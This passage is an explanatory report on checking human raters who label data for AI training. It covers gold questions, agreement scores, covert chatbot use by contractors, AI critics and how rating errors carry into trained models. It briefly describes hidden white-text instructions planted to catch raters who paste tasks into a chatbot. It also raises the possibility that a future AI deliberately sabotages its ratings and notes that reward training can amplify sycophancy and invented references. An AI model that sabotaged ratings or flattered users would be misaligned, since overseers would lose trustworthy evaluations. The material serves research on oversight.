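| Entry test | The applicant doesn't understand the guidelines | The applicant gets help with the test, then works without it |
| Gold questions | The rater guesses or doesn't read | The rater takes care only over items that look like tests |
| Several raters per item | One person slips | The majority outvotes the person who noticed the fault |
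| Agreement score | The rater applies the guidelines differently from everyone else | The rater gives the answer that others will probably give |
| Reviewer | The rater misses a fault that a second reader notices | The rater leaves the checking to the reviewer |
| Speed monitoring | The rater clicks without reading | The rater waits before submitting |

The last column follows from the incentives, and researchers have documented only some of these responses.

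### Tests with known answers

Suppose a vendor gives each rater five gold questions with two options each, and passes anyone who gets at least four right. There are 32 equally likely ways to guess. Five of them contain one mistake and one contains none, so a guesser passes 6 times in 32, or 18.75 per cent of the time. A guesser is less likely to pass a test with more questions, even if the pass mark stays at 80 per cent.

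| Gold questions | Needed to pass | Guessers who pass | Raters with 90% accuracy who fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 18.8% | 8.1% |
| 10 | 8 | 5.5% | 7.0% |
| 20 | 16 | 0.6% | 4.3% |

Longer tests cost more because the vendor pays raters to answer gold questions, whose answers it already has. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (2021) cites a rule of thumb that the number of gold questions should equal the square root of the number of labels a worker provides. A rater who labels 400 items would get 20 gold questions, and one who labels 25 would get five. The check is therefore weakest for new raters, whom the vendor knows least about.

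A vendor with few gold questions has to reuse them, and workers notice the repeats and flag them. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) also warns that annotators can defeat the method by colluding. The paper proposes using preference comparisons with highly certain answers as gold questions. This is fair to raters because it avoids penalizing reasonable judgements on disputed comparisons, but the most certain comparisons also tend to be the easiest.

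A rater who gets 98 per cent of easy comparisons right but only half of the hard ones would make 18 mistakes on 900 easy comparisons and 50 on 100 hard ones. If all the gold questions are easy, the rater scores 98 per cent, and the vendor learns nothing about the hard comparisons, where nearly three-quarters of the mistakes occur. Planting a false claim in an otherwise good answer makes a harder gold question, and the answer key is just as certain because whoever wrote the claim knows it is false.

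Gold questions don't work for rubrics or written comments, which have no single right answer. A researcher interviewed for *On the state of reporting in crowdsourcing experiments* (2021) called quality control of open-ended text "almost near to impossible".

Entry tests use known answers too. In *Whose Assessment of Distress?*, Aquilina, Li and Lin (2026) had people judge whether the writers of Reddit posts were in distress. Applicants first labelled ten practice posts and had to match the researchers' labels on at least seven. Someone guessing among the three levels of distress would pass only about 2 per cent of the time.

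The entry test could also have excluded people who understood the instructions but judged distress differently, even though the study's purpose was to learn how communities differ on this. Aquilina and colleagues reduced the risk by choosing practice posts that their own three annotators had labelled with high confidence. An entry test also can't show how carefully someone will work a month later.

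### When raters share a mistake

Vendors often give an item to several people and keep the majority's answer. This corrects slips that raters make independently. If each rater has an 80 per cent chance of being right, the majority of three raters is right about 90 per cent of the time, and the majority of five about 94 per cent.

When a mistake is persuasive enough that most raters miss it, a majority vote is less likely to catch it than a single rater. If each rater has only a 40 per cent chance of noticing a false claim, a majority of three notices it 35 per cent of the time and a majority of five 32 per cent. Wen and colleagues' reading task included such items.

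Scoring raters by how often they agree can penalise the most accurate one. Suppose Mia and Leo always prefer the longer answer, which is the worse one in 30 of 100 comparisons. Nora checks the facts and gets all 100 right. Mia and Leo agree with each other every time, but Nora agrees with them in only 70 comparisons, so she gets the lowest score.

| Rater | Correct verdicts | Average agreement with the other two |
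|---|---|---|
| Mia | 70 | 85% |
| Leo | 70 | 85% |
| Nora | 100 | 70% |

Mia and Leo agree with each other perfectly, including on their 30 mistakes. A vendor that dismissed the lowest scorer would lose Nora.

As with the HealthBench doctors, agreement also looks high when one answer is much more common than the other. If two safety raters each mark a random 95 per cent of answers as safe without reading them, they will agree on about 90.5 per cent. Researchers often correct for this with Cohen's kappa:

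kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

The two safety raters get a kappa of about 0 because they agree no more often than chance predicts. Mia and Leo get a kappa of 1 because they always agree. Correcting for chance agreement reveals when raters guess independently, but not when they make the same mistake.

### Learning to predict the client

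If raters can lose their jobs over a low agreement score, their safest answer is the one the person checking would give. Miceli and colleagues found workers answering this way at an Argentine labelling firm, which they describe in *Between Subjectivity and Imposition* (2020) along with a similar firm in Bulgaria. When asked what quality meant, staff at both firms and managers elsewhere said in various ways that it meant doing what the client expects.

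A possible client wanted the Argentine team to count the vehicles in a video of a petrol station and invent the categories themselves. Nobody had told the team what counted as a van, and a quality analyst explained, "We try to guess what the client would value the most." The analyst worried about accuracy because each annotator counted a different category and nobody repeated the count, but said the client would not pay for cross-checks.

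A reviewer at the firm recalled feeling sure of her interpretation on an earlier project until the client rejected it. She then concluded that she had been wrong all along. She was right to defer on a category such as "van", because the client decides what the category is for. Deferring in the same way would be harmful if the client had made a factual mistake.

Platform workers have stronger reasons to give way. Miceli and Posada's *The Data-Production Dispositif* (2022) draws on interviews with people including 43 workers in Argentina and Venezuela, and on the instructions those workers received. One set of instructions included a warning that people who gave low-quality responses "will be banned and not paid". Workers on the Venezuelan platforms had to earn between $5 and $12 before they could withdraw any money, and lost their earnings if the platform banned them first.

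One of these workers, Gonzalo, labelled hateful posts for a client whose idea of hate differed from his own. He said of the clients, "if they don't consider something hateful, they will mark your work as wrong". His example was a call to kick Latinos out, which the client wouldn't count as hateful but a Latin American reader would. A worker in this position can keep a high accuracy score only by recording the client's view, so the client receives labels that seem to confirm it.

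Workers also wrote guides in Spanish that explained the English instructions and how to keep accuracy scores high. In group chats, they warned each other about tasks that marked correct answers as mistakes. The guides can prevent misunderstandings, and the warnings protect careful workers from a bad answer key, though a vendor might call this collusion.

Raters are right to match the client's view when they apply company policy, but not when the company wants people's own views. The founder of the Bulgarian firm said that labelling problems usually come from differing interpretations rather than laziness, and a briefing or an agreement score can reveal those differences. Both studies mostly covered image labelling and predate ChatGPT, so they show how the incentive works but not how strongly it affects preference raters today.

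### Reviewers and speed checks

A reviewer can notice things that no automatic score covers, such as a comment that praises an answer for a claim the answer doesn't make. But reviewers often work under the same constraints as raters. Suppose 20 of 100 ratings are wrong, 14 because the rater hurried and six because the rater couldn't open a source. A reviewer who has more time but also can't open the sources corrects 12 of the hurried ratings and none of the other six. The remaining eight errors have then passed review.

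At the two firms that Miceli and colleagues studied, annotators usually took their doubts to a superior instead of discussing them with one another. At the Argentine firm, a question could go from annotator to reviewer, team leader, quality analyst and finally the client. Referring questions upward produces consistent answers, but nobody recorded who had decided what, so a mistake would be hard to trace to its source.

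Speed is easier to monitor. In *Whose View of Safety?* (2025), raters judged whether AI-made images were harmful. Software flagged suspicious behaviour, and a person then decided whether to keep the rater's data. Spending less than 10 to 15 seconds per item, with an occasional long pause, was a warning sign, but the data could still be kept if the rater had written thoughtful comments.

That threshold suits images but would be far too low for long texts, so the minimum should depend on the length of the item. A rater who knows about the check can also click quickly and then leave the page open. If the vendor also sets a time target, raters learn to submit within a normal-looking range, whether or not they have checked anything.

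Strict checks can remove a large share of the data. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) asked experienced workers to score AI answers to tasks from their own occupations. The researchers excluded the 11.6 per cent of participants who failed more than one of four attention checks. They also excluded people who gave nearly identical scores, spent very little time on a page, contradicted themselves or gave implausible estimates of how long a task would take. Altogether, they discarded and replaced about 43 per cent of the data they first collected.

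At that rate, a company would have to buy about 175 ratings to keep 100. The 43 per cent that were discarded were not necessarily wrong. Each participant scored five answers to the same task, and someone who gave all five a 7 may have been careless or may have found them equally good. Raters who know about this filter can pass it by varying their scores arbitrarily. The tasks had no answer key, so Mertens and colleagues couldn't test whether the ratings they kept were more accurate than the ones they discarded.

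### Contractors dismissed for using AI

A chatbot can pass most of these checks. It answers easy gold questions correctly, its ratings match those of other raters who use the same chatbot, and it writes fluent comments for the reviewer. If a rater secretly copies its ratings, the company pays for human judgement but gets chatbot ratings it could have bought for far less. Permitted use is different because the company knows which ratings the chatbot affected.

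In September 2026, Cox reported that contractors on OpenAI projects had lost their jobs for using AI in their work. One contractor called it "pretty much the one thing that will get you kicked off ASAP". Another admitted using AI for "a little boost" and shared what appeared to be a termination letter, which mentioned problems with the "authenticity" of the work. This contractor had felt no joy in the job or sense of contributing to society.

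An internal document that Cox obtained tells reviewers how to catch raters who use AI. Reviewers should "judge the overall pattern, not one clue". The clues include repeated words, heavy use of dashes and very fast work. Reviewers may not use detection software such as GPTZero, which the document calls unreliable. They also may not use AI themselves, even to correct their grammar or translate a comment. If they suspect a rater, they must not explain why, because the rater could then hide the AI use better.

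Keeping the clues secret makes cheating harder, but it also leaves falsely accused raters less able to defend themselves. Suppose 100 of 1,000 raters use AI, and reviewers correctly suspect 80 of them. If reviewers also suspect 5 per cent of the other 900, they wrongly suspect 45 people, more than a third of the 125 suspects. A rater who naturally writes formally and with many dashes would be at particular risk and wouldn't learn what to change.

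Mercor, the employer of two of the contractors, told Cox that its contracts strictly prohibit using language models to complete projects. It said it invests heavily in detecting misuse and immediately removes anyone it confirms has used AI. OpenAI declined to comment, according to Cox. According to Futurism, a Mercor spokeswoman had also told the Wall Street Journal that contractors must install time-tracking software and that some had been caught using AI to rate AI outputs.

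Mercor's own statements are the best evidence that this quality failure happened at a labelling vendor. The anonymous accounts and the document add detail about how reviewers look for it, but they aren't evidence of how common it is. One contractor said that when colleagues post an example and ask whether it is AI, the answer is usually yes, but people post only examples that already look suspicious. Dismissals also provide no information about the raters whom reviewers failed to catch, or about how many bad ratings reached a model before anyone noticed.

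### How common is covert AI use?

Researchers have measured AI use mainly in written crowdwork. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2023 estimate by Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West that 30 to 40 per cent of crowdworkers used language models to produce text. More recently, 34 per cent of participants on the crowdwork platform Prolific told other researchers that they used AI to answer open-ended questions.

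Velutharambath and colleagues surveyed 155 researchers between August 2025 and March 2026. Of the 100 who had collected free text from crowdworkers, 44 had seen AI-written responses. This doesn't show how many workers used AI, because a researcher who found one AI-written response counts the same as one who found hundreds. Among researchers with more than five years' experience, the share who had seen such responses was 60 per cent, perhaps because they had run more studies or had learnt what to look for. Nine of the 155 respondents said they had used AI to fill in parts of the survey itself.

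The 44 researchers relied mostly on the same clues as OpenAI's reviewers. Twenty-eight noticed an AI-like style and 28 noticed unusually fast work, while only five used detection software. Seventeen rejected the work, and 13 took no action against the workers.

Writing style can't reveal AI use when a rater only clicks on the better answer. Aquilina and colleagues therefore monitored participants' behaviour. They banned AI, blocked known browser agents, and flagged anyone who selected and copied text from a post, since people often paste text into a chatbot. They flagged 38 per cent of those who began the study at the screening stage. Some of those flagged may not have used AI, because people also copy text to translate it or look up a word. The check would also miss someone who photographed the screen with a phone.

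### Scoring what a rater adds to an AI's answer

Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, proposed a method that needs neither written text nor an answer key. The company first has an AI model rate the same items. It then tests whether raters agree with each other in ways that the model's answers can't explain. For each rater, it compares two kinds of agreement:

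score = agreement with a colleague on the same item − agreement with the colleague's answer to a different item that the AI rated the same way

Suppose the AI prefers answer A in each of 100 comparisons, while a colleague working honestly prefers A in 70 and B in 30. A rater who copies the AI chooses A every time and matches the colleague on 70 per cent of the items. But those choices also match the colleague's answers to randomly chosen other items 70 per cent of the time, so the copier scores 0.

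An honest rater also prefers B in 30 comparisons, 24 of them the same as the colleague's. The two agree on 88 of the 100 items. If their answers were matched at random, they would agree on 58 per cent (0.7² + 0.3²), so the honest rater scores 0.88 − 0.58 = 0.30. The rater earns this score by noticing, along with the colleague, when the AI was probably wrong.

Zhang and colleagues tested the new method on 10,461 preference comparisons after replacing some of the raters with simulated cheaters, who copied GPT-4, answered at random or nearly always gave the most common answer. The new method scored a real rater higher than a cheater 85 per cent of the time, compared with 65 per cent for plain agreement and 50 per cent for chance. In the worst tenth of the simulated crowds, plain agreement scored the real rater higher at most 40 per cent of the time, so it tended to rank cheaters above real raters.

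The method works best when the company's model is the one the cheaters used, and the company may not know which one that was. It also needs several people to rate each item, and some of the "real" raters in the data may themselves have been cheating. It isn't designed to catch someone who forms a judgement and then blends it with the AI's. Honest raters who agree with the AI on nearly everything can also score low. A vendor could reasonably use a low score to choose whose work to examine, but an error rate of 15 per cent in such pairs is too high for automatic dismissals.

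A high score doesn't prove accuracy either. If Mia and Leo both prefer longer answers and the AI doesn't, their shared bias looks like something valuable that only people contribute.

### Choosing the worst answer on purpose

A fourth contractor, who had trained models for various AI companies, told Cox that they sabotaged ratings. They would either "pay zero attention to the results and choose randomly" or choose the worst output, and they doubted that it made much difference when hundreds of others were rating too. Cox doesn't say which companies were affected or whether any of them discarded the ratings. We can't tell from one anonymous account how many raters do the same, but the possibility is worth testing for.

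Consistent sabotage is easier to detect than guessing. On five gold questions with two options each, someone who always picks the worse answer gets none right, while a guesser gets four or more right 18.75 per cent of the time. Someone who sabotages half the items and guesses the rest would get four or more right about 1.6 per cent of the time. A company could also reverse a consistent saboteur's ratings and use them, whereas random ratings contain no information about the answers.

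Gold questions catch saboteurs only if the saboteurs treat them like any other task. A saboteur who recognises the gold questions can answer them correctly and deliberately give bad answers to the rest.

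## Does help from AI make raters more accurate?

Vendors often forbid raters to use AI, but a company can build AI help into the task and then know what help each rater saw. The help might be a verdict, a list of possible faults or a set of sources. The main danger is over-reliance, which means that raters accept the AI's judgement when it is wrong.

### When a rater and an AI do better together

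Suppose an AI checks 100 claims and gets 80 right, while a rater working alone gets 70 right. If the rater also misjudges every claim that the AI gets wrong, no way of combining their verdicts can beat 80. If the rater is instead right about 12 of the AI's 20 mistakes, combining their verdicts could get as many as 92 right.

| | Rater right | Rater wrong |
|---|---|---|
| AI right | 58 | 22 |
| AI wrong | 12 | 8 |

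They disagree on 34 claims. A rater who sees the AI's verdicts and always knows whom to trust would get 92 right (58 + 34). One who always gives way to the AI would get 80, and one who settles disagreements by tossing a coin would get 75. For true-or-false verdicts:

accuracy together = share both get right + (share only one gets right × chance of trusting the right one)

To be more accurate than the AI alone, the rater has to pick the right answer in more than 22 of the 34 disagreements, or about 65 per cent. So the two must make different mistakes, and the rater must be fairly good at telling which of them is wrong. The eight claims that both get wrong stay wrong, because the rater has no reason to recheck an answer the AI agrees with.

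### Google DeepMind's fact-checking study

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) tested several kinds of help on 1,918 sentences from answers that Google's Gemini chatbot had given to real users. The raters were crowdworkers screened for general competence but not for skill at checking facts. They decided whether all the factual claims in each sentence were accurate, and could search the web. The correct label was the majority judgment of three people with special training in fact-checking.

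The AI assistant was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro. It split a sentence into claims, searched the web, picked out quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times per sentence, took the most common verdict, and measured the AI's confidence as the share of usable runs that gave that verdict. Across all the sentences, the AI was right 87.7 per cent of the time, while individual raters were right 75.1 per cent of the time.

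Jain and colleagues then compared ten groups, averaging 72 people each. One group had no help, and the others saw different parts of the AI's work. The results below cover the 280 sentences on which the AI's confidence was 62 per cent or lower. The AI got only 60.5 per cent of these right. "No clear change" means no statistically significant difference from the group without help.

| Help shown | Overall accuracy | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
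|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results | 68.7% | No clear change | No clear change |
| Search results and selected quotations | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0%, no clear change |
| Judgement | No clear change | Better | No clear change |
| Judgement and confidence | No clear change | Better | Worse |
| Judgement, reasoning and evidence | 69.8% | 86% | Worse |
| Judgement, reasoning, evidence and confidence | No clear change | 84% | Worse |
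| Debate | 64.9% | No clear change | No clear change |

Raters who saw the AI's judgement with its reasoning and evidence did much better than unaided raters when the AI was right, but worse when it was wrong. Their accuracy on the sentences the AI got wrong was about 45 per cent (calculated from the group's overall accuracy), compared with 61.5 per cent for unaided raters. The gains and losses nearly cancelled out. The raters relied too much on the AI even though the screen warned them that its verdict could be incorrect.

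Selected quotations were the only help that improved overall accuracy significantly. Raters could check the sentence against them without being given a conclusion. This fits the earlier finding that raters often lack the means to check a claim. The quotations could also be sound when the AI's final verdict was wrong, which may be why they did no harm.

Search results alone neither helped nor hurt, although raters who saw them spent the most time on each sentence. Debate, in which raters saw one AI argument that the sentence was accurate and another that it wasn't, had no clear effect either, though a better version might. The researchers hadn't trained the AI to argue both sides, and the two arguments were twice as long as any other kind of help, so raters may have ignored them.

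Raters also improved with practice, which made the AI's help less useful. In a later round, unaided raters from the same pool scored 82.7 per cent on the full set of sentences. On the 280 difficult ones, they scored 74.1 per cent without help and 70.0 per cent when they saw everything the AI had produced, including its confidence. Quotations no longer made a significant difference. A company that tests an assistant on new raters could therefore adopt one that makes experienced raters less accurate.

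### Dividing the work by confidence

Instead of asking each rater whom to trust, a company can decide by a rule. Jain and colleagues accepted the AI's verdict when its confidence was above 62 per cent and used a majority vote of unaided raters for the other 280 sentences. On those sentences, the raters' vote was right 71.3 per cent of the time, compared with 60.5 per cent for the AI:

280 × (0.713 − 0.605) ≈ 30 more correct verdicts

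Thirty sentences are 1.6 per cent of 1,918, so overall accuracy rose from 87.7 to 89.3 per cent. The raters were less accurate than the AI over the whole set, but they improved the result because they judged only the 15 per cent of sentences where they were more accurate.

Combined accuracy was 91.3 per cent when the raters had the selected quotations. Some of this further gain probably came from practice, since people from the earlier rounds could take part again. In the later round, the same division of work was 90.3 per cent accurate with unaided raters and 90.5 per cent with quotations.

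The method works only if the AI is less accurate when it is less confident, as it was here. Jain and colleagues also chose the 62 per cent threshold using the same sentences they report results for, so the method may look slightly better than it would on new sentences.

### Why raters accept wrong suggestions

The rating form can make accepting a suggestion easier than rejecting it. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) showed 2,784 people tables from company reports, each with a greenhouse gas figure "according to the AI". The researchers had prepared the figures themselves and made some wrong. Half the participants only had to say whether a figure was correct, while the others also had to enter the right figure whenever they rejected one.

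People who had to supply a correction accepted more wrong figures but rejected fewer correct ones, so their overall accuracy barely changed. Still, a form that asks for a written reason only when the rater disagrees with the AI will tend to add the AI's errors to the ratings. A company could ask for a reason whether the rater agrees or disagrees, or never ask for one.

Participants noticed 82 per cent of spelling and copying errors, such as two swapped digits, but just 31 per cent of errors they could recognise only by understanding the rules for what counted. A company most needs a human check for this second kind of error.

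About 1,200 participants had answered a survey on their attitudes to AI a week earlier. Those who had more favorable views of AI and automation accepted more wrong figures and were less accurate. A bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants made no meaningful difference. Jain and colleagues similarly found that a larger bonus, equal to a rater's hourly pay, didn't reduce over-reliance. People may already have been trying hard.

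The company could have raters record their own verdict before they see the AI's. Jain and colleagues cite experiments in which this reduced over-reliance on the AI. It would also give the company two verdicts to compare, but the task would take longer.

### When the AI helps to write the answer key

Many rating tasks have no correct answer to check against. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) registered their predictions and then studied such a task with 410 annotators. The annotators read passages from community conversations, most of them about COVID-19 and vaccination in New York, and marked the themes in each passage. Five people labelled each passage, and a theme counted if at least three chose it.

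Some annotators worked alone, while others saw themes suggested by GPT-4, shown as plain text, as text labelled as coming from an AI, or as options already highlighted on the form. The suggestions didn't speed people up. On the New York passages, annotators averaged 54 seconds per passage without help and between 66 and 79 seconds with the suggestions, although part of the difference may come from an extra question about how useful the suggestions were. With the suggestions, annotators also felt more confident and thought they understood the task better, but their results on simple comprehension checks didn't change.

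Without help, the annotators' majority vote included 40 per cent of the themes that GPT-4 had suggested. With the suggestions on screen, it included between 81 and 87 per cent. The number of passages given one theme, people basing their decisions on data, rose from 4 to 19 when GPT-4's suggestions appeared as text. A researcher using the assisted labels would have reached a different conclusion about why people got vaccinated.

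Schroeder and colleagues then used each set of labels as an answer key to grade GPT-4. They used the F1 score, which combines the share of the model's labels that are in the key with the share of the key's labels that the model found. A perfect score is 1. GPT-4 scored 0.47 against the labels from people working alone and 0.79 against the labels from people who had seen its suggestions as text.

For example, suppose an AI assigns one theme to each of 100 passages, and people working alone would choose the same theme for 50 of them. When they see the AI's choices, they accept another 30. The AI's score rises from 50 to 80 even though its labels are the same, because the answer key now includes the 30 labels people accepted after seeing them.

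The experiment can't show that the assisted labels were worse, since nobody knows which labels were right. Some suggestions may have helped annotators notice themes they had missed because they were tired or hurried. But a company can't use labels that a model has influenced as independent evidence of how good that model is. Checking agreement between annotators would hide the problem, because the suggestions increased agreement. All five annotators agreed on 8 per cent of GPT-4's suggested themes when they worked without the suggestions, and on 38 per cent when the form highlighted them.

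### CriticGPT and its successors

An AI critic points out possible faults and leaves the final verdict to the rater. OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022) reported that people found flaws in summaries much more often when they could read a model's criticisms. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) described CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI trained to criticise code.

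To train it, contractors inserted subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT and described each one. They then compared several critiques of the altered code, and could easily see which had found the bug because they knew where it was. The contractors had a median of five years' experience with Python and took about 50 minutes to write a critique of their own.

CriticGPT found substantially more of the inserted bugs than the contractors did. People preferred its critiques to human ones 63 per cent of the time for code with naturally occurring errors. But it reported nonexistent bugs and flagged trivial problems more often than people did. Longer critiques identified more real bugs and contained more false alarms.

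Contractors who started from CriticGPT's comments could delete, edit or add to them. Their critiques were more thorough than those of people working alone, and contained fewer invented or trivial problems than CriticGPT's. The combined critiques were no more thorough than CriticGPT's alone, so the contractors helped mainly by removing false alarms. Digital Trends quoted OpenAI as saying that people with CriticGPT's help outperformed those without it 60 per cent of the time.

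McAleese and colleagues also ran the critic on ChatGPT training answers that a rater had called "flawless", most of which weren't code. When the critic reported a problem, a person reviewed the answer with the critique in view, and in 24 per cent of these cases decided that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. When a second rater judged "flawless" answers without critiques, only 6 per cent got similarly poor ratings. The comparison exaggerates how much the critiques improved people's judgement, because the 24 per cent covers only answers the critic had flagged. Some reviewers may also have believed false alarms. Even so, the critic was useful for deciding which answers to check again.

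By late 2025, OpenAI had moved from researching AI critics to using one daily. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2025) describes an AI reviewer that can read a whole software project and run its code, whereas CriticGPT judged short extracts. The reviewer checks every code change proposed at OpenAI, and in October 2025 it also handled more than 100,000 changes a day from outside the company.

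OpenAI designed this reviewer to miss some bugs in exchange for fewer false alarms, because programmers stop using a tool that wastes their time. Trębacz and colleagues express the value of a comment as:

value = (chance it is right × cost it saves) − cost of checking it − (chance it is wrong × cost of a false alarm)

Suppose a correct comment saves 30 minutes, checking any comment takes 5 minutes, and a false alarm wastes another 10. A comment with a 50 per cent chance of being right then saves the programmer 5 minutes on average (15 − 5 − 5), while one with a 20 per cent chance loses 7 minutes (6 − 5 − 8). Raters paid by the task have another reason to ignore comments, because they aren't paid for the time they spend checking them.

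Programmers changed their code after 52.7 per cent of the AI reviewer's comments, and after 46 per cent when Codex, OpenAI's coding system, had written all the code. They found many comments worth acting on, but neither figure measures how many bugs the reviewer missed. The same underlying model writes Codex's code and reviews it, so it may overlook the same bugs in both jobs. Trębacz and colleagues warn programmers not to treat a clean review as a guarantee.

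### Letting raters choose their own tools

Some developers try to keep AI out of human ratings altogether. *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025) describes how the research team caught an annotator using a language model and then hid instructions in white text that would affect a chatbot if someone pasted the task into it. By contrast, *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), from the Chinese developer Skywork AI, describes a project in which fewer than 20 trained annotators could use search engines and leading AI models while comparing answers.

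Annotators had to check facts with a search engine and use an AI model to run code and verify that it worked. They remained responsible for their verdicts and could not rely entirely on AI to reach them. For each pair of answers, they also received AI-written notes on what a good answer needed and how to judge it. If they still couldn't tell which answer was better, they discarded the pair.

Liu and colleagues tested these rules by training reward models on data that the same annotators checked in three different ways. Each reward model's score is its average across tests of how well it picks the better answer.

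| What the annotators had | Reward model's average score |
|---|---|
| No newly checked data (starting model) | 71.0 |
| The conversation and two answers | 71.4 |
| The same, with AI-written notes | 72.1 |
| The full rules, with search engines and AI models | 74.2 |

The three sets of data contained different comparisons, and reward models trained on them before checking already differed by up to 0.6 points. The 0.4-point gain without tools could therefore be chance, but the 3.2-point gain with the full rules is probably real. The experiment didn't separate the effect of search engines from that of AI models. Judging by Jain and colleagues' results, the sources may have helped more than the AI's opinions.

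Liu and colleagues also compared several ways of labelling against their own human-checked labels. On objective questions, AI judges alone matched 75 per cent of these labels, and people without AI tools matched 81 per cent. AI judges guided by human work matched 87 per cent, or 93 per cent when they also saw similar examples that people had labelled. But the annotators had used AI tools to make the human-checked labels, so the comparison favours methods that involve AI, much as the assisted labels favoured GPT-4.

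### What AI judges have taken over

AI judges now do most of the labelling in some projects. Skywork's final collection contains 26 million comparisons, and people fully checked fewer than 500,000. The rest passed through automatic filters, and AI judges decided many of the cases where a reward model's prediction didn't match the existing label. OpenAI uses automated checks to score a model's code during training. These checks are deliberately set to flag possible problems more readily than the reviewer that programmers see, because a false alarm in training doesn't interrupt anyone.

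The accuracy of AI judges depends heavily on the question. Liu and colleagues report scores on JudgeBench, in which a judge must pick the objectively correct answer from a pair. GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, averaged 59.8 per cent. OpenAI's o3-mini, a 2025 model that reasons before answering, averaged 86.2 per cent at its highest effort setting. It got every coding comparison right but only 67.5 per cent of those that tested knowledge. Newer models are probably better, but a high score on code would still be a poor guide to a judge's accuracy in other subjects.

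Liu and colleagues found that AI was more efficient and reliable than their annotators on mathematics and programming, where few annotators were experts in everything they saw. On subjective questions, AI judges working alone matched only 63 per cent of the human-checked labels. Part of this gap arises because people disagree with each other, as they did about the research proposals in *TASTE*.

People also check the scores that AI judges give. For *EVA-Bench* (2026), a test of AI systems that hold spoken conversations, seven professional linguists scored samples so that the developers could compare their scores with an AI judge's. Two linguists scored each sample separately, using only the judge's own instructions and rubrics. This is a fair test of whether the AI applies a rubric as a person would, but if the rubric leaves out something important, the linguists and the AI can agree and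 both miss it.

Jain and colleagues expect people to keep a role for three reasons. An AI judge can have weaknesses that a person lacks, a future AI might deliberately sabotage its ratings, and only people can say what they want in a new situation. The third reason applies no matter how accurate AI judges become. The first reason depends on finding the items that people still rate more accurately than the AI, which requires correct labels from someone more reliable than either the raters or the AI.

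Such labels will be harder to get as AI judges become more accurate than the specialists who write them, because when the two disagree, it will no longer be clear which is wrong. Inserting bugs on purpose, as was done for CriticGPT, partly avoids this problem, but it tests only for mistakes that someone thought to insert.

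## Which rating errors end up in the trained model?

Errors that many raters share are the most likely to end up in the trained model, because independent errors partly cancel out.

### Random errors weaken the signal

Suppose raters prefer answer A to answer B with probability *p*, and slips of attention then reverse a share *e* of their choices at random. A wins in the data when a choice for A survives or a choice for B gets reversed:

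recorded probability = (1 − *e*)*p* + *e*(1 − *p*) = (1 − 2*e*)*p* + *e*

*Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* (2026) derives this formula and shows that ordinary training teaches a model the recorded probability instead of the true one. The table applies it to the earlier example in which 73 raters in 100 prefer A. The last column gives the number of comparisons needed to identify A as the better answer, divided by the number needed for the same confidence without errors.

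| Choices reversed | Recorded preference for A | Reward difference | Comparisons needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73% | 1.00 | 1 |
| 10% | 68% | 0.78 | 1.7 |
| 20% | 64% | 0.57 | 3.3 |
| 30% | 59% | 0.37 | 7.7 |
| 40% | 55% | 0.19 | 32 |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | No number is enough |
| 75% | 38% | −0.47 | The model learns to prefer B |

The answer raters prefer still wins most comparisons as long as errors reverse fewer than half of their choices. Careless clicking rarely gets near that limit, because someone who clicks at random still picks the answer they would have preferred half the time. If four raters in ten click at random, they reverse only 20 per cent of all the choices. However, the amount of data needed rises steeply as errors increase. *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* (2025) similarly concludes from theory that training tolerates noise when good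 and bad answers are easy to separate, and needs far more data when they aren't.

### Shared errors survive a majority vote

If three raters judge independently and each is right 70 per cent of the time, their majority is right when all three or exactly two of them are right:

0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.784

If each rater is independently right 70 per cent of the time, a majority of three is right 78.4 per cent of the time and a majority of five 83.7 per cent. Suppose, though, that 20 of 100 comparisons contain a cue that misleads everyone, such as an invented reference that nobody has time to check, and that the 70 per cent rate holds only for the other 80. One rater then gets 56 of the 100 right, a majority of three about 63 and a majority of five about 67. Adding more raters can't raise the total above 80.

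Keeping only the comparisons on which all three raters agree makes the data worse. They agree on the right answer in about 27 of the 80 ordinary comparisons and on the wrong one in about two, but they agree on the wrong answer in all 20 misleading comparisons. About 45 per cent of the kept comparisons are therefore wrong, compared with 37 per cent under a simple majority vote. If the same raters also label the test data, the company may not notice, because the answer key will contain their shared mistakes.

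### Training searches for what the reward model overvalues

When developers train a language model to earn high rewards, they usually add a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* gives a formula for the ideal result of this training, where exp is the exponential function:

odds of A over B after training = odds before training × exp(extra reward for A / strength of the penalty)

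In that paper's example, strained raters raise a comforting answer's share of choices from 50 to 53 per cent, which gives it 0.12 of extra reward. Suppose the starting model writes the comforting answer and its rival equally often. With a penalty strength of 1, the trained model writes the comforting answer 53 per cent of the time, the same share as among the raters. A weaker penalty can greatly amplify the raters' slight preference, with the share rising to 77 per cent at a strength of 0.1 and 92 per cent at 0.05.

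Developers can also have a model write many answers and keep the one with the highest reward, a method called best-of-N. Suppose one answer in 20 contains an invented reference and the reward model always scores such answers highest. With 64 answers per prompt, the system will choose one with an invented reference 96 per cent of the time.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) proves that training on a reward makes a behaviour more common when that behaviour is over-represented among the starting model's high-scoring answers. The effect also depends on how often the starting model behaves that way. If it almost never invents references, for example, training has few instances to reinforce.

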